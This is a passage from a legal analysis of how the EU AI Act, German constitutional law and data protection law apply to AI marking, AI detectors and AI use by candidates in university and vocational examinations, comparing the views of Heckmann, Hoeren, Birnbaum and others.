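Heckmann and colleagues are inconsistent about drafting examination questions. In their case studies, they state that this activity is not on the Annex III list, so the exemption is irrelevant, but at Level 2 of the five-level scheme they rely on the exemption. The system is not high-risk under either reading, but the provider must document and register it only if it needs the exemption. The reading in the case studies is more convincing, because writing a question does not involve evaluating anybody's answer.

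### Why the authors reject AI detectors

AI detectors estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. Heckmann and Rachut rejected them in the 2024 article, as did Heckmann and colleagues in the 2026 opinion. Their main argument is that the examining body must prove cheating with facts that others can check, and the candidate must be able to rebut those facts. A detector supplies only a probability, based on criteria that it has learned from data and that nobody can reconstruct. Plagiarism software, by contrast, shows matching passages that an examiner can compare. In the opinion, Heckmann and colleagues therefore do not accept existing rules on plagiarism software as a legal basis for detectors.

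The 2024 article added an argument based on the Schufa judgment. If a detector's score decisively influences the finding that a candidate cheated, the restrictions of Article 22 apply. If the university replies that the score has no influence on the decision, it has no good reason to process the candidate's data, and using the detector is disproportionate. The argument works well against a university that claims to treat the score as both useful and unimportant, but less well against one that uses the score only to decide which essays to examine more closely, since a score can prompt an investigation without deciding its outcome.

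In their 2026 opinion, Heckmann and colleagues write that developers can use detectors to train text generators to evade them, so any measurement of a detector's reliability soon goes out of date. They also cite research by Liang and colleagues suggesting that detectors are more likely to attribute texts by non-native speakers to AI. A better detector could overcome these problems, but candidates would still be unable to contest its reasoning.

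The opinion is less absolute in its five-level scheme. On level 3, the authors mention, without clearly adopting, the view that detection is lawful if the AI only provides hints and people investigate and justify any accusation. They assign reliance on the scores themselves to level 4 and add that one could call such decisions arbitrary and therefore unlawful from the outset.

Examiners who stop using detectors might look for other signs of AI. In November 2023 the Munich administrative court accepted a text's rigour, dense content and lack of errors as prima facie evidence of AI use, so the candidate had to show that something else explained them. Heckmann and Rachut objected that there is not yet enough experience of what a typical AI-written examination looks like, and that this approach penalises good students for writing well. They concede that particular circumstances may sometimes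 allow an examiner to infer AI use. Whether universities and chambers can ban AI at all depends partly on whether they can prove its use.

### Hoeren's reading for universities

Hoeren (2025), in *Rechtsgutachten zur Bedeutung der europäischen KI-Verordnung für Hochschulen*, interprets the same provisions for universities. Hoeren directs the institute for information, telecommunications and media law at the University of Münster and wrote the opinion for a project funded by the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. He agrees with Heckmann and colleagues on the basic rule that a system that awards the final grade without human assessment is high-risk, while one that prepares a real human decision can be exempt.

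They also largely agree on general chatbots such as ChatGPT. These are not high-risk merely because somebody could use them for marking. A university or chamber becomes the provider of a high-risk system only if its staff repeatedly and systematically use the chatbot for such a purpose. Hoeren explains that this change of role is irreversible, so a single prompt cannot be enough. He treats students differently because a university cannot supervise them as it does employees. For them it is enough to exclude high-risk uses in the terms of use, as long as the students know about the exclusion.

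Hoeren is more permissive about suggested grades. He accepts the exemption for a non-binding suggestion if the examiner questions it and takes responsibility for the final decision. Heckmann and colleagues would also consider how much of the content the AI has assessed, since extensive assessment may influence even a careful examiner. They take automation bias more seriously, but Hoeren's approach is easier to follow because a university can instruct examiners to question every suggestion but can hardly measure how much a suggestion has influenced them.

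The clearest disagreement is over formative assessment, which gives learners feedback during a course, while summative assessment records their final performance. Heckmann and colleagues hold that Annex III covers both, and they cite Hoeren as apparently disagreeing. Hoeren excludes self-study and feedback tools that only students can see, because he reads every use in point 3 as involving an AI decision about a person that an institution then uses. Straub leans towards the broader reading, arguing that a tool that repeatedly assigns someone to a low level, or withholds certain material, can shape that person's education without awarding a grade.

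The wording of Annex III favours the broad reading of Heckmann and colleagues and of Straub, since it expressly includes learning outcomes used to steer the learning process. But the practical gap between the readings is smaller than it looks, because Hoeren's exclusion does not cover the tutoring system in the 2026 opinion, which gives teachers access to results that they use for grades. The readings mainly differ on a tool that adapts exercises for a learner and shows the results to nobody else. On the broad reading, its provider could face the full high-risk duties, and the profiling rule might block the exemption.

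The European Commission could settle much of this in its guidelines on the high-risk rules, which it had announced for February 2026. Straub hoped that they would distinguish formative from summative assessment with practical examples. The guidelines would help providers and supervisory authorities, but they do not bind the courts. Heckmann and colleagues say that the exemption needs further clarification, including by the courts, and according to the preface to Hoeren's opinion, final clarity is expected only from case law. A German court could refer the question to the EU Court of Justice, whose interpretation would be binding. That may take years, since the high-risk duties for education do not apply until December 2027. Even after a ruling on what "materially influence" means, national courts would still have to establish whether a particular examiner had really checked the machine's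 work.

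## Innovation, fundamental rights and the Act in Germany

A university or chamber that bans AI from an examination must be able to prove that a candidate used it. In *Examen mit oder trotz ChatGPT*, the slides of a 2023 talk on university examinations, Heckmann set out four possible responses to ChatGPT: banning it, tolerating it, allowing it and "shaping" its use. He saw legal problems with the first three.

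Heckmann thought a university could in principle ban text generators, because examiners decide which aids candidates may use. Such a ban raises no difficulty in an examination hall. In an online examination at home, the university would have to monitor candidates, and an open-book format can make this even harder. He called control almost impossible for term papers and theses. A blanket ban is also too vague outside the hall, so the university would have to specify which kinds of technical help it forbids.

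Tolerating ChatGPT would spare a university the work of writing and enforcing rules. But strong and weak students might then hand in work of similar quality, which could violate equal opportunity. Students also would not know what they were allowed to do, and German constitutional law requires state bodies to act clearly enough for people to know their legal position. Express permission solves the problem of uncertainty, but if it covers everything, it can still hide differences in ability.

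Heckmann therefore preferred to redesign examinations around the interaction of people and machines. In his seminar in the summer of 2023, students were to write papers with ChatGPT, document their prompts and the output, check the facts and add sources. This fourth option overlaps with his third because it also permits the use of AI under conditions, but it requires examiners to decide in advance what they are assessing.

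### AI as co-author

In their 2024 article, Heckmann and Rachut turned this into advice for universities. They would normally forbid generative AI in supervised examinations, where invigilators can enforce a ban and some subjects require candidates to do everything themselves. They would allow it, even as co-author, in unsupervised written work such as term papers and bachelor's theses.

Their main argument was that a ban on AI in unsupervised work is unlawful because a university cannot check compliance, and students who obey it lose out to those who do not. This went further than Heckmann's talk a year earlier. They also pointed out that graduates will use generative AI at work, so universities should teach students to use it well.

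Another reason was that it is difficult to draw a line. Heckmann and Rachut ranked uses of AI by how much of the work remains the student's own: learning a subject, researching the set question, polishing a finished text, getting ideas and a first draft, and writing the text jointly. The first three resemble help that students have long had from search engines, friends and proofreaders. They called drafting a grey area because it is hard to separate the student's share from the machine's. A university that allows AI drafts might as well allow co-authorship, which they considered the boldest step but perhaps the easiest to put into law.

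Examiners would then assess how well the student had revised the AI's draft, found sources it had missed and corrected its invented claims. The more work the AI had done, the more quality control they could demand from the student. Heckmann and Rachut expected that even weak prompts would soon produce good texts. As models improve, students have less to correct, and examiners must set harder tasks to see what a student can do.

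### Birnbaum's stricter view

Birnbaum took a much stricter position in a German administrative law journal in 2023. He argued that AI is a forbidden aid even if the examination rules do not mention it, because candidates may not use anything that replaces the work they must do themselves. On his view, a submitted text must not adopt the AI's wording directly or indirectly.

Heckmann and Rachut called Birnbaum's argument circular because he assumes that AI replaces the work that counts, which he would have to show. They also objected that he treats all kinds of AI alike and sets a stricter standard than universities had previously applied to term papers.

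The objection works well for research and spelling correction, but less well for a paper that an AI wrote from start to finish, because the student's own work is missing. Heckmann and Rachut would not accept such a paper either, since they say that work without visible revision by the student fails to meet the requirements. The two sides differ here mainly on the consequence. Birnbaum would treat the paper as cheating, while Heckmann and Rachut would give it a bad mark. A bad mark has the practical advantage that the examiner does not have to prove who wrote the text.

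The 2026 opinion applies the same reasoning to vocational training. Heckmann and colleagues expect that ordinary office programs, databases and search engines will soon include AI, so that nobody could complete unsupervised work without it. They conclude that examination regulations cannot contain a blanket ban on AI. In supervised electronic examinations, a chamber can block AI on the devices it provides, or allow it for part of the time, if it tells candidates beforehand.

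Heckmann and colleagues acknowledge that administrative courts in Munich and Hamburg have sided with the stricter view. Both are courts of first instance, and no supreme court has ruled on the question. Still, they cite only legal literature, and no court rulings, for their own position. They also report that examining bodies in vocational training have mostly treated using AI as cheating. A candidate who relied on the opinion and used AI would be taking a considerable risk.

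If an examination allows AI, somebody has to decide when the result still counts as the candidate's own work. Heckmann and colleagues require the human contribution to be decisive, and good revision may meet that test even if the candidate wrote little of the text. Morgenroth, another commentator they mention, favours a human share of half. The decisive-contribution test is fairer to a candidate who rewrites a few crucial passages, but an examiner who sees only the finished paper can hardly apply it. Heckmann and colleagues try to solve this through the design of the examination. Questions can draw on recent events or the candidate's own experience, and an oral examination can follow the written work. They also say examiners should stop giving marks for qualities that AI can supply without any skill from the candidate, such as polished language.

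They reject a general duty to submit complete prompt histories, because these create work for everyone and do not reliably show how the candidate used AI. They make an exception for tasks that include reflecting on the use of AI, which would probably cover Heckmann's 2023 seminar.

### The constitutional argument

Chambers of industry and commerce are public bodies, so they must respect the fundamental rights in the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. Heckmann and colleagues begin with Article 12, which protects the freedom to choose an occupation and train for it. It entitles trainees to receive the training they need and sit the required examinations, but not to have innovative teaching or AI tools, unless training and examinations become completely unrealistic.

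They think this could change, because the Vocational Training Act requires training to prepare people for a "changing world of work". Their evidence on how far work has changed is mixed. The opinion's introduction describes AI as present in almost every part of the economy, but a later chapter quotes a 2025 report by the Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training, which found AI less common in German companies than the public debate suggested. If the institute was right, trainees in most occupations could not yet have claimed a right to AI training.

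Article 12 also limits what chambers may do. A compulsory examination restricts access to an occupation, and the state can justify this only by the need to protect people who will later depend on the work of those who pass. Heckmann and colleagues conclude that an examination is inadmissible if an AI system could pass it by itself, because it then no longer shows that a candidate is competent. It therefore neither protects those people nor compares candidates fairly.

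This is their most far-reaching claim. It applies even if no candidate actually cheats, and it covers more examinations each time the models improve. Taken literally, it would already rule out many take-home papers on standard questions. A chamber could add a supervised or oral part, but this takes examiners' time, and the opinion does not estimate how many examinations would have to change.

Heckmann and colleagues next argue from Article 3, which guarantees equality and, in examinations, equal opportunity. If only some candidates use AI in unsupervised work, candidates are working under different conditions, and Heckmann and colleagues hold that the chamber must respond even though it did not cause the difference. The same can apply to preparation if access to AI largely determines who passes. They accept that complete equality is impossible, since candidates also differ in money, learning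 conditions and ability. But an examination may require AI only if the training institution provides a tool that candidates can use lawfully, particularly under data protection law.

An institution that wants to process candidates' data with AI needs a legal basis, because the processing interferes with their right to control their personal data. Existing provisions often cover only the data an institution needs to run courses and examinations, such as names, addresses and dates of birth. Institutions therefore turn to consent, but Heckmann and colleagues doubt that they can rely on it because of the imbalance of power, the same reason they give under Article 22 of the GDPR. Candidates can also withdraw consent for future processing, which makes it a poor basis for a marking system.

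Finally, Heckmann and colleagues argue that changes to examinations need a statutory basis if they affect equal opportunity or occupational freedom, because Parliament must itself decide matters that are essential to fundamental rights. Parliament could write the rules into the Vocational Training Act or authorise others to issue them. Heckmann and Rachut had argued in 2024 that even a ban on generative AI in university examinations needs such a basis, as a general permission does.

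In 2020 Bavaria's parliament authorised a regulation on remote examinations during the pandemic, and Heckmann and Rachut drafted it for the state's science ministry. In their 2024 article they doubted that AI would lead to a similar law, because few people felt any pressure to act. They advised universities to write their own rules in the meantime, and the 2026 opinion likewise treats a provision in examination regulations as better than nothing. This is sensible practical advice, but it does not solve the constitutional problem, because if a matter is essential, a chamber's own regulations cannot replace the decision that parliament has failed to make.

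### Why complying with the AI Act is not enough

The AI Act regulates how companies may market AI systems and how institutions must handle them, but it does not authorise a German chamber to mark examinations with one. Heckmann and colleagues stress that the Act supplements data protection, examination and vocational training law and does not replace them. A chamber could buy a marking tool that meets every requirement of the Act, train its staff and supervise the tool properly, and still act unlawfully because no German statute allows it to mark examinations this way.

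No provision expressly gives exam candidates a right to a human examiner, but the Vocational Training Act assigns examinations to boards whose members must be knowledgeable and suitable. Heckmann and colleagues infer that the members must be people. Examiners may use AI to prepare their marking if they still reach their own judgment and give reasons for it.

Data protection law makes even preparatory marking with AI doubtful. In their constitutional chapter, Heckmann and colleagues write that it would often be disproportionate under the existing legal bases, since examiners can mark properly without it. Yet elsewhere they recommend it as a way to stay out of the high-risk class. Even if a tool is exempt from the high-risk rules and compatible with examination law, the chamber may have no right to feed candidates' scripts into it. Someone who used only the opinion's checklist on high-risk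 systems could easily miss this.

Other laws add conditions. Heckmann and colleagues read Germany's General Equal Treatment Act as allowing training bodies to use only systems that produce non-discriminatory results. That is stricter than the AI Act's requirement that training data be as free of bias as possible, and it is doubtful whether human examiners could meet such a standard. A company's works council must agree to any AI system that can monitor trainees' performance. A chamber that wants to train a system on examination questions must get the rights from the people who wrote them.

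Liability law may give examination candidates little help. A candidate wrongly failed by a faulty system usually suffers a financial loss, for instance by starting to earn later, and Heckmann and colleagues explain that product liability and general tort law do not normally cover this. They do not discuss official liability, under which German public bodies can owe compensation for purely financial losses. This would be an obvious claim to consider if a chamber held the examination.

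Despite these restrictions, Heckmann and colleagues are open to a larger role for AI in marking. They outline a future statute that would set quality standards for AI marking and procedures for checking its results. The aim would be marking that is more consistent and depends less on individual examiners' subjective views, rather than marking without errors. They want solid data and broad public agreement first, and until then AI can only assist. A chamber would have to collect some of those data in trials, which would also need a legal basis.

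### Whether the benefit justifies the effort

The AI Act permits high-risk systems, but Heckmann and colleagues want institutions to weigh the benefits against the effort. They are most sceptical about fully automated marking. They write that a chamber should think carefully about whether the time it saves on marking is worth the work of meeting the high-risk duties, in addition to the need for a statutory basis.

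The opinion gives no figures for the costs or the savings. Much of the cost of a marking system, such as legal review and staff training, is probably similar whether a chamber marks a hundred scripts or ten thousand, while the savings grow with the number of scripts. Large chambers, or several chambers sharing a system, would therefore have a stronger case for using one. Sharing would be fairly natural because examination questions are usually already written for more than one region.

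Heckmann and colleagues conclude that the law does not prevent sensible uses of AI in vocational training, but that these uses need careful design. They recommend a repeating cycle in which an institution records how people already use AI, ranks each use by its legal sensitivity, identifies the legal limits, writes rules, evaluates them and revises them, treating no rule as final. The cycle resembles the "agile" regulation that Heckmann called for in the bidt portrait, applied to a single institution. Because it has no end point, an institution's estimate of costs should include ongoing legal work.

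### Supervision in Germany and the burden of overlapping laws

The AI Act applies directly in Germany, but the country needs its own law to decide who enforces it. Germany missed the August 2025 deadline, and the Bundestag, the federal parliament, did not vote on an implementing law until June 2026. The law gives the central role in supervision to the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications and energy. There is no known comment by Heckmann on this law, and the 2026 opinion does not discuss it. Naming a supervisor gives chambers someone to ask about the Act but does not create the statutory basis for AI marking that he and his colleagues consider necessary.

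Hacker, Kilian and Costas instead saw the main burden in overlapping laws and legal uncertainty in a 2025 study, for which they conducted 15 interviews and held a workshop with 15 stakeholders. A study of this size can show where people run into contradictory or unclear rules, including problems that lawyers would miss when reading the statutes, but it is too small to establish how common these problems are or how much they cost. Participants who have to comply with the rules also have an interest in describing them as burdensome.

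Heckmann and colleagues also complain of legal uncertainty, but they explain it differently. Trainees do not know which tools they may use, companies do not know what to prepare them for, and examiners lack criteria for telling a candidate's own work from work left to AI. Heckmann and colleagues blame this mainly on the lack of supreme court rulings and on examination rules written when an "aid" was a physical object or a calculator. On this account, chambers need more law, or at least more specific law. Removing overlaps between the AI Act and the GDPR would save chambers some work, but the German legislature would still have to say whether, and under what conditions, a machine may help to mark an examination.
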